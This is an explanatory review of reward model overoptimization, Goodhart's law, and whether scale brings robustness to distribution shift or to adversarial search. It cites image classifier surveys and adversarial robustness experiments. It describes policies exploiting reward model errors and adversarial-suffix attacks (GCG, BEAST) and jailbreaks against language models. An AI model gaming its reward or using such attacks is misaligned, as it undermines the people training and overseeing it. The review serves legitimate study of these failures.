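# Reward Model Size, Overoptimization, and Whether Scale Brings Robustness to Distribution Shift or to Adversarial Search

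## Reward models and two kinds of robustness

A reward model is a neural network that scores answers. Developers train it on human comparisons so that, of two answers to the same question, the one people would prefer gets the higher score. They then use the score to train a language model. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, did much to turn networks that only continue a text into assistants that follow instructions. But the score only predicts what people prefer, and a language model that trains against a reward model for long enough starts to produce answers that score well and that people dislike. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) mentions repetitive, long-winded and stylistically overdone answers among the results.

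Larger reward models suffer less from overoptimization. Whether still larger ones would eliminate it depends on whether the failure is more like distribution shift or adversarial search. In research on image classifiers, larger models with more training data handle unfamiliar photographs better, but they improve much less on images that someone has searched for to fool them.

### Training a reward model and optimizing against it

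In an early large example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) wanted a model that writes good summaries of Reddit posts. They had paid labelers choose the better of two summaries of a post, and gathered about 64,000 such judgments. Their reward model was a language model that could already summarize, with an added output layer that produces a single number.

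Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(people prefer y to z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer y, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible on average, with y the answer the labeler picked and z the one the labeler rejected:

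loss = −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z))

The loss is close to zero when the picked answer scores much higher than the other. When the network ranks the pair wrongly, the loss grows roughly linearly with the gap between the scores. The loss depends only on score differences, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The labels are also noisy. In the summarization project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

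The language model that developers then optimize is the policy. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling: draw n answers from the policy, score them all, keep the top one. This needs no further training, but someone has to pay for n answers every time. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's own weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Its usual objective is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

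Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the policy it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers y generated by the new policy, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

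A case in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* illustrates the size of a nat. If one samples from the original policy until an answer falls in a set with probability p, the KL divergence from that policy is −log p, so ten nats correspond to waiting for a one-in-22,000 answer.

Best-of-n has a formula of its own:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL divergence, we can replace each answer's score with its rank among all the answers the policy might give, expressed as a number u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n such numbers has density n·u^(n−1), while a single draw has density 1. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the best-of-n answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

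For n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 it gives 11.00 − 1.00, or about 10 nats. Using sixty times as many samples adds only about four nats, which is why best-of-n suits light optimization. In OpenAI's summarization work, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before quality began to drop.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. In their counterexample, a policy has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely single answer is far below 1. Yes-or-no answers never meet that condition, but answers of a paragraph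 or more usually should, even at n = 60,000.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

The proxy reward is the score that the policy is optimized to increase. What people actually want is not available as a number, so experimenters check the proxy against a reference called the gold reward. Human judges can supply the gold reward, but they are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a fixed reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller proxies on comparisons it had labelled. As they optimized against a proxy, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell. Overoptimization means optimizing past the peak in gold reward. Larger proxies were more resistant to it. Such experiments plot reward against KL divergence, measured in nats. Reinforcement learning uses many more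 nats than best-of-n for the same gain, so nat counts are only comparable between runs of the same method.

An imperfect proxy does not have to produce such a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example: a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change how responses are ranked, so best-of-n cannot do harm. The damage comes from errors on the responses that optimization moves toward.

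Overoptimization is one instance of Goodhart's law, the old observation from economics that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this happens:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy value also selects for whatever noise is in the proxy.
- Extremal: selection leads into a region where the proxy and the goal no longer go together as they did before.
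- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that raises the proxy, or changes its causes, and breaks its link with the goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, takes advantage of the fact that the proxy is in use.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may apply that rule at lengths where it is false. Simple, well-behaved regressional error would slow the rise in gold reward without reversing it. The researchers did not expect adversarial Goodhart in their experiments because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. "Adversarial" has a different sense in adversarial robustness, the subject of the next few paragraphs, which requires only a search procedure and not an agent with goals.

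### Two definitions of robustness

Both notions of robustness can start from the same object. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define the error set E of a classifier as all the inputs it gets wrong. Let p be the distribution of ordinary inputs and q some other distribution, which the tester fixes without regard to the classifier. Then

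average error under shift = P(x ∈ E), with x drawn from q

worst-case error = P(some input within distance ε of x is in E), with x drawn from p

The average depends on how much of E the shifted inputs happen to hit, while the worst case depends on whether any part of E, however small, lies near an ordinary input. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) draws the same contrast between fog, blur and noise at roughly their real-world frequency and small changes tailored to one classifier.

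*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides the field differently. It reserves "natural" for unedited photographs and counts both simulated fog and adversarial images as synthetic. That makes sense for a study of photographs. For reward models, it is more useful to separate inputs that someone chose by consulting the model from inputs chosen without consulting it. By that standard, simulated fog belongs with the unedited photographs.

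The two quantities can be very far apart. Ford and colleagues consider a linear classifier on small colour images, each made of 3,072 numbers. When random noise is large enough to make the classifier wrong 1% of the time, the typical noisy image lies at distance 5.54 from the original. The nearest error lies at distance 0.23, more than twenty times closer. Real networks in their experiments came close to this linear prediction. They concluded that errors found by search exist because errors under random noise do, and that training that reduces one tends to reduce the other, which is a reason not to separate the two kinds of robustness too sharply. But in a space with that many dimensions, average error has to fall almost to nothing before the nearest error moves far away.

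Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, u(x, y) the answer's true worth, and e(x, y) = r(x, y) − u(x, y) the amount by which the score overstates that worth. Average error under shift is the rate at which the model misranks pairs of answers from a fixed new source, such as another language or another company's chatbot. For the worst case, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful when it finds two answers that the reward model and the gold reward rank in opposite orders.

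### Why reward optimization falls between the two

A policy's answers form a probability distribution, and the reward model has an average error on it. In that respect, optimizing the policy looks like ordinary distribution shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats it that way and defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training answers and on the optimized policy's answers.

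The trouble is that nobody fixed this distribution without regard to the model. For the objective with a KL penalty, the best possible policy has a known form, which Beirami and colleagues also use:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Substituting u + e for r splits the last factor into exp(u/β) · exp(e/β). The first part gives more weight to better answers, as intended. The second gives an answer more weight the more the reward model overrates it. With β = 0.5, an answer scored two points too high gains a factor of about 55 over an accurately scored one. When β is large, the policy barely changes, so the relevant error is the average over its usual answers. As β shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring answers, and the relevant error becomes close to a worst case.

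Best-of-n makes the same transition in countable steps as n increases. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is rubbish that the reward model scores above everything else. That flaw would be almost undetectable on a test set drawn from the policy. Best-of-1,000 selects such an answer on about 10% of prompts, and best-of-60,000 on more than 99%.

Optimizing a policy against a reward model is still not quite an attack, because an attacker looks for errors, while optimization favors high scores, some of which are deserved. The starting policy also limits what sampling can find. Strings of random characters to which it gives almost no probability will not turn up in 60,000 draws, however well they would score. Reinforcement learning can move further from the starting policy, since each update builds on the last. When a developer swaps in a better reward model, optimization pushes the policy toward the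 new model's errors. Each reward model is therefore tested on a different distribution, whereas a photograph collection stays the same for every classifier tested on it.

### Three observable differences

Since the definitions do not settle where reward optimization belongs, evidence has to, and there are three things to look for.

One question is whether unusual answers that nobody searched for also defeat the reward model. If answers from odd sources get inflated scores about as often as optimized answers do, the problem is unfamiliarity. If the model scores nearly all of the unusual answers sensibly and only a search finds failures, the problem looks adversarial. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, made a similar comparison on an artificial image task with practically unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors lay close to the true boundary between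 classes, where people hesitate too. Errors found by search lay almost everywhere and were often blatant. But when the search was confined to realistic images, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. That is mildly encouraging for reward models, because a policy begins its search among fluent, realistic answers.

Another test is whether failures carry over to other models. An answer that exploits a gap in the preference data should get too high a score from any reward model trained on those data, while one that exploits an accident of a single network's weights should not. There are signs of both. Gao and colleagues mention substantial correlation between reward models, while *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) points out that models with the same training data can behave very differently on shifted inputs. Bukharin and colleagues use such disagreement in their attack, which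 searches for answers that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly. Of the three tests, this one separates the two kinds of failure least cleanly, because models can also disagree under a natural shift, and adversarial images sometimes work on classifiers other than their original target.

The last question is whether more scale removes the failures, and the answer depends heavily on the test. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that its makers kept because one particular classifier, ResNet-50, got them wrong. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it, and that accuracy climbed steeply among the stronger ones. So scale can fix failures that were selected against one model, as long as the selection isn't repeated against the larger models. With a larger reward model it is repeated, because the policy searches again.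 A fair test is therefore to enlarge the reward model, repeat the search against it, and measure how much harder it is to find a bad answer that scores well. This would show whether that difficulty rises with reward model size as accuracy on unfamiliar photographs does, or lags behind as resistance to adversarial images has.

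## Surveys of image classifiers under natural distribution shift

As image classifiers improve, their accuracy on unfamiliar photographs rises so regularly that a model's score on an ordinary test is often enough to predict it. Most of the early evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that vision researchers used to train and compare models through the 2010s. By 2020, hundreds of trained ImageNet classifiers were available for researchers to survey as a group.

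### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions, for a total of about a billion predictions. The classifiers included 78 standard models, 86 that used a technique meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains.

Accuracy on a shifted test doesn't settle which of two models is more robust. In their example, model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is a point better on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points where A loses 5. To separate robustness from general skill, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to the standard models, so that β(x) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

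ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test. Suppose standard models that score 80% and 90% on the standard test usually score 68% and 80%, respectively, on the shifted one. Then A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B has an effective robustness of −4 points.

A technique can raise ρ without doing any good, for instance by lowering standard accuracy while shifted accuracy stays put. So there is a companion measure, relative robustness:

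τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

where f′ is the model f with the technique added. A useful technique needs positive values of both.

One of the main tests of natural distribution shift was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by closely following the original ImageNet procedure. People do about equally well on both sets, but classifiers do worse on the new one. Among standard models, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² rounds to 1.00). It also predicted accuracy well on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects at odd angles and in odd places (r² = 0.95). Newer architectures were more accurate on both the original and shifted test sets, but the relationship between the two accuracies barely changed.

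The accurate models that did rise above it rose only slightly, and most had trained on much more data. On ImageNetV2, ρ was 2.1% for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5% for networks trained on a billion Instagram images, and 1.1% for NoisyStudent, a Google network that used 300 million images. But another network trained on the same 300 million images had a ρ of −0.23%, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Taori and colleagues also trained classifiers on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, and found that accuracy fell on both tests while ρ stayed the same.

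Many of the techniques meant to make classifiers robust worked against simulated fog or adversarial noise, but most helped little on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corrupted images and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Among the classifiers surveyed, robustness to attack essentially did not predict how well a classifier would handle new photographs, so measuring one cannot replace measuring the other.

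Adversarially trained models were an exception on two of the tests, which used short runs of video frames that look nearly identical to a person and scored each classifier on the worst frame of the run. These models had an average ρ of 6.7% on one video set and 4.9% on the other. However, their overall accuracy was lower. Among models built on ResNet-50, average relative robustness was −8.5% and −0.7%, so an ordinary network still got more of the worst frames right.

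Nobody edited those frames, so Taori and colleagues count the shift as natural. But the worst frame depends on which classifier is being tested, so choosing it is a small search against the model, over about twenty candidates. It makes sense that adversarial training would help there and not on ImageNetV2. However, one adversarially trained network also gained robustness on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions that nobody selected against a particular model. Its ρ was 22.7% and its τ was 5.7%.

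### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the regularity holds. They trained more than 3,000 models on several datasets and plotted shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy. Both axes use the probit scale, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This scale spreads out the scores near 100%, since 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On these axes the models often fall on a straight line.

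| Shifted test | R² of the line | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.2, a remake of the CIFAR-10 test of small images | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 test images with simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

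Models can fit a line closely and still do worse on the shifted test. If the line has slope 1 and sits 0.4 below the diagonal on probit-scaled axes, a model with 84% ordinary accuracy gets about 73% on the shifted test, and one with 97.7% gets about 94.5%. The gap shrinks from more than 11 points to about 3, although neither model has any effective robustness.

Miller and colleagues then tested what moves a model along the line. On CIFAR-10.2 they varied settings including model size, regularization and the optimizer. They also measured networks after every pass through the training data and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the images. The models stayed on the same line in every case, with an R² of 0.99. Older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests also fell on the line, at much lower accuracy.

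The line fits some shifts poorly. In Camelyon17, a classifier has to spot tumours in tissue images, and the shifted test uses images from a hospital that contributed no training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. On CIFAR-10, plain Gaussian noise also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. The R² rose to 0.93 when the researchers gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that it varied in the same directions as real images.

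### Why a line appears, and why an adversary can break it

The idea for the matched noise came from a small theoretical model. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the input x be Gaussian with mean y·μ and variance σ² in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy is

acc = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

Now shift the data. The mean μ becomes aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1, and σ becomes cσ. Substituting these into the formula and applying Φ⁻¹ gives

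Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + (b/(cσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The last term depends on the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. If Δ is random and independent of θ, that cosine is typically about 1/√d. With 100,000 dimensions, as in one of the researchers' simulations, this is about 0.003, so every classifier falls almost exactly on the line.

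An adversary who knows θ can choose Δ to point opposite to θ. The cosine between them is then −1, more than 300 times its typical size, and ordinary accuracy no longer predicts shifted accuracy. Extra training data that contain information about Δ can have the opposite effect, because training can turn θ towards Δ and raise the classifier above the line.

This is a toy model of linear classifiers, but its condition also applies to reward models. The line holds only if the shift is chosen independently of the model. Reward optimization doesn't meet that condition, because the policy's answers depend on the reward model's scores.

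### When higher ordinary accuracy predicts lower shifted accuracy

The correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy sometimes turns negative even without an adversary. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by combining wrong labels with a misleading cue. In one experiment, networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five, and the digit's colour predicted the label less reliably in the shifted test than in the training data. Ordinary and shifted accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, the networks that did better on ordinary data did worse on shifted data. More than 400 networks trained on satellite images showed the same reversal when the researchers tied labels to geographic regions and added label noise.

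The reversal occurred only when both factors were present and the networks had memorized their training labels, including the wrong ones. When the researchers stopped training early or regularized more strongly, the correlation was weaker but stayed positive. In a simulated linear version of the setup, more data raised accuracy on the original distribution but lowered it on the shifted one, as long as some labels were wrong. This is probably because memorizing a wrong label requires relying on irrelevant features, and a larger dataset contains more wrong labels.

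Preference data are noisy too, and they contain misleading cues such as length, so a reward model that fits every label would risk this reversal. Stopping training well before that point should reduce the risk.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found a less contrived version of the problem in standard benchmarks. They searched each shifted test set for a subset on which ordinary accuracy and shifted accuracy were as negatively correlated as possible, then checked it on models not used in the search. In a set of 71,433 chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies across models was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models that had improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions around the lungs and heart. The subset covered about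 half the data in a test of toxic comments, but only 6% in a set of sketches.

Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets made up of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. So the subsets Salaudeen and colleagues found were not just collections of hard or mislabelled examples. If a policy's optimized answers fall in a region where better reward models do worse, a good average result will not reveal it.

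### Moving along the line and rising above it

Larger classifiers score higher on shifted photographs because they score higher on photographs in general, which moves them along the line. People often confuse this with the claim that size lifts a classifier above the line, for which the surveys give little support. Classifiers have risen above it mainly because of broader training data. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a more recent image benchmark, larger versions of the DeiT3 classifier lost less accuracy under shift, but this doesn't establish that size lifted them above the line, because models that only move up a line like the one in the worked example also lose less accuracy.

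CLIP, which OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), became the best-known model above the line. It learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text, and it can classify a photograph by comparing it with the written names of the classes. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on ImageNet labels. Its gap between standard and shifted accuracy was up to 75% smaller than that of ImageNet models with similar standard accuracy.

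Fitting a simple classifier to CLIP's internal features using ImageNet's labels removed nearly all of the model's effective robustness. Standard accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, roughly three years of progress at the time, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why CLIP was robust in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. CLIP's developers had already ruled out model size and architecture. The remaining candidates were the amount of data, its variety, language supervision during training, the use of language at test time, and the loss function. To test language supervision, they paired 463,622 ImageNet photographs with their original titles, descriptions and tags from the photo site Flickr. A CLIP-style model trained on these pairs fell on roughly the same line as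 ordinary classifiers, so language supervision wasn't responsible. Fang and colleagues concluded that nearly all of CLIP's gain in robustness came from its more varied training images.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) challenged this measurement in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They pointed out that ImageNet is in-distribution only for models trained on it. CLIP-style models do relatively poorly on ImageNet, so the curve predicts a low shifted score for them, which they easily beat. When the researchers instead took their ordinary test set from YFCC, the photo collection on which they had trained some CLIP models, the ImageNet models looked more robust than the CLIP models.

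Their remedy uses both kinds of test set at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ordinary test sets, the expected shifted accuracy β satisfies

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit x + w₂ · logit y + b

where logit t = log(t/(1 − t)) and w₁, w₂ and b are fitted constants. The line becomes a plane. For models trained on a sample of LAION, a large public collection of web images with text, average effective robustness fell from 5.96% to about zero. For models trained on YFCC it fell from 2.59% to 0.77%. The plane also fits much better: on ImageNet-R, in the comparison with LAION models, R² went from 0.216 to 0.982. A few gains survived. Some downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION still beat the prediction by 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, though by only 1.3 on average over four shifted sets. The method also requires knowing what every model trained on, which rules out most commercial models.

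The other question was whether CLIP had already seen sketches and paintings in training. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reported that CLIP kept most of its advantage when trained without the images most similar to the test images. But Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, some 12 million, were still renditions. When they trained CLIP only on 57 million ordinary photographs filtered from the web data, it did markedly worse on renditions. This is consistent with OpenAI's original results, in which CLIP read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, worse than a basic statistical model working from raw pixels. CLIP's training data contained almost no images of that kind.

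Both sides agree that broader data raise accuracy on more kinds of images, but they disagree about whether to call that robustness or coverage. The distinction matters in practice for reward models because coverage helps only with the kinds of answers that the preference data include.

### Does the pattern hold for language models?

The surveys above are now history, and most of the classifiers in them are small and old. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for the same regularity in language models, using over 6,000 checkpoints. They compared losses, where a lower loss means that the model gives the correct text a higher probability. The loss on one dataset predicts the loss on another through a shifted power law:

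L₂ ≈ K · (L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that the training data allow on the two datasets, and K and κ are fitted constants. The models moved to a different curve when the researchers changed the pretraining data, but stayed on the same curve when they changed the model size, optimizer settings or context length. Even replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a quite different architecture, made little difference.

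This is close to what the image surveys found: the data determine a curve, and size moves models along it. But the models the researchers trained themselves had only around 400 million parameters, and the researchers thought it possible but unlikely that size would affect the curve at larger scales. They also had no matched pairs of ordinary and shifted tests, so their curves relate results on general text to results on a range of tasks and don't isolate the effect of a shift.

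The nearest equivalent of ImageNetV2 is GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the frontier models of the time lost little or nothing. Models more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to lose more, which suggests that they had seen those problems in training. Leaking the original test into the training data makes a model look less robust than it is, unlike the leak suspected with CLIP, which was of the shifted test.

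Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. For maths, *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports agreement between model rankings of about 0.62 to 0.99 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings. In *BenchScope* (2026), all 15 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively over the full population of models, but six pairs correlated negatively within one subset. A trend that runs from weak models to strong ones may therefore not help in choosing between two similar models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the link between ordinary and shifted performance as so familiar that it subtracts the effect of ordinary performance before comparing shifted tests with one another.

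Results on deliberately altered questions are less consistent. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) evaluates 23 language models on benchmarks reworded without changing the meaning. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, larger models tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop in accuracy, but the relationship varied widely across tasks. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which changes the names and numbers in maths problems in several languages, relative drops were bigger for larger Gemma-3 models but smaller for larger GPT-OSS models. The researchers suspect that differences in training recipes explain this contrast.

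Neither result contradicts the line, because a drop in accuracy does not measure effective robustness. A weak model that is close to guessing on a multiple-choice exam has little accuracy to lose, so a larger model can lose more and still score higher on the reworded questions. But both results count against expecting size alone to make a language model less sensitive to how someone phrases a question.

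## Scaling experiments on adversarial robustness

The reworded exam questions were the same for every model. When researchers instead design a new attack for each model, size alone does not reliably make models more robust. Most of the improvement comes from adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs found by attacking it.

### Adversarial training of image classifiers

Write f for a classifier with weights θ, L for its loss, and δ for a change to an image x whose correct label is y. Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimize

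average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], where no pixel changes by more than ε

A common value of ε is 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's range. The method needs a lot of compute because it runs a new search for every training image. With a ten-step search, each training step takes about nine times as much compute as usual. The standard measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack.

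Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary accuracy is close to 100%. Robust accuracy on it rose from 44% to 71% in six years, and the best models were often very large. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much further computing power could take it. They trained 320 classifiers with 36 to 266 million parameters, took the best result at each level of compute, and fitted

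robust accuracy = k · C^0.01

where k is a constant and C is the training compute in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would take a classifier from 70% to about 71.6%. The fit is moderately good (R² = 0.76) and covers two orders of magnitude of compute, so it says little about much larger runs.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of model size and data. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted

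loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is a floor that remains at any scale. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The fit showed that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. With the same compute, a 79-million-parameter network beat that 267-million-parameter model by about a point. A bigger run then set a new record of 73.71%.

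But the fitted curve flattens near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic data. Reaching human level would take about 10^30 FLOPs, up to a billion times the compute used for the paper's best models.

To estimate human accuracy, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best classifier. Assuming people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy is 90.46%, close to where the curve flattens. The attack had altered 727 of the images so much that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some now clearly showed something else. Without those images, the human estimate rises to 96.46% and the classifier's accuracy to 79.49%. The altered images therefore explain part of the plateau, but a gap of about 17 points remains between people and the classifier. Tests of reward models need the same check,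 since some outputs that receive high scores deserve them.

Scale has improved robustness more on ImageNet. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites AdvXL, a 2024 project. AdvXL's best classifier had about a billion parameters and trained on about five billion examples. It reached 71% robust accuracy, more than ten points above earlier work, although the attack could change each pixel only half as much as in the CIFAR-10 tests.

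*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a much stronger effect of size, and finds it largely independent of how the classifiers were trained. For a model with x parameters, the attack success rate in percent follows

141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(x)

so a tenfold larger model fails 13 points less often. However, the "attacks" behind this average include random perturbations, geometric masks, simulated corruptions such as fog, and the renditions of ImageNet-R. These inputs look fixed in advance, so they measure average error under shift, and the result agrees with the surveys of natural shift.

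### Larger language models without adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough experiment on language models. It used Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so they differ in little besides size.

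The researchers turned each model into a classifier by training it on 20,000 examples of a task. Pythia models did six tasks: spotting spam, judging film reviews, checking whether two passwords match, picking the longer of two words, and two tasks built from human preference data, called Helpful and Harmless. In these last two, the classifier picks which of two conversations has the better-behaved assistant. This is close to what a reward model does, except that a reward model scores each answer separately. Qwen2.5 models did four of the six tasks, and their chat versions were also tested on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse.

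Each attack added a short string of tokens to the text. One attack used random strings. BEAST searched for strings using only the model's outputs, and GCG, the strongest attack, also used the model's gradients. Howe and colleagues counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that a weak classifier's ordinary mistakes would not be counted as successful attacks.

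Size alone gave no consistent protection. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, increasing the model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful, and size made no difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 models did somewhat better on film reviews and Harmless, but not on spam and not clearly on Helpful.

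The preference tasks seem easy to attack. The researchers ran GCG for ten steps on spam and film reviews but only two on Helpful and Harmless, to keep attack success rates away from 0% and 100%. Even without an attack, every model got fewer than 75% of the Helpful and Harmless comparisons right, so many of the correct choices were probably made by a small margin.

On StrongREJECT, larger models were steadily more robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Howe and colleagues think this is because these models were the only ones in the comparison that had safety training. However, Zaremba and colleagues point to a benchmark study in which models pretrained with more compute tended to be less robust to jailbreaks.

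From the attacker's side the trends were much smoother. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the attack compute, then roughly

log₁₀(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b

When attacks rarely succeed, their success rate ρ grows as κ^a, where κ is the attacker's compute. The exponent a was often smaller for larger models, so extra compute helped the attacker less. For the BEAST attack on the spam task, however, a was larger for larger models. There was no threshold of compute below which a model was safe.

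### Adversarial training and the offence–defence slope

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against attacks in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples from the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved.

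Larger models needed fewer training rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more total compute because each round uses more on a larger model. They kept any initial lead, but training did not widen it.

Size made more difference when the attack changed after training. When the adversarial string moved from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it moved to the beginning, no model was reliably protected, whatever its size. When models trained only against random strings, small ones gained more resistance to GCG than large ones.

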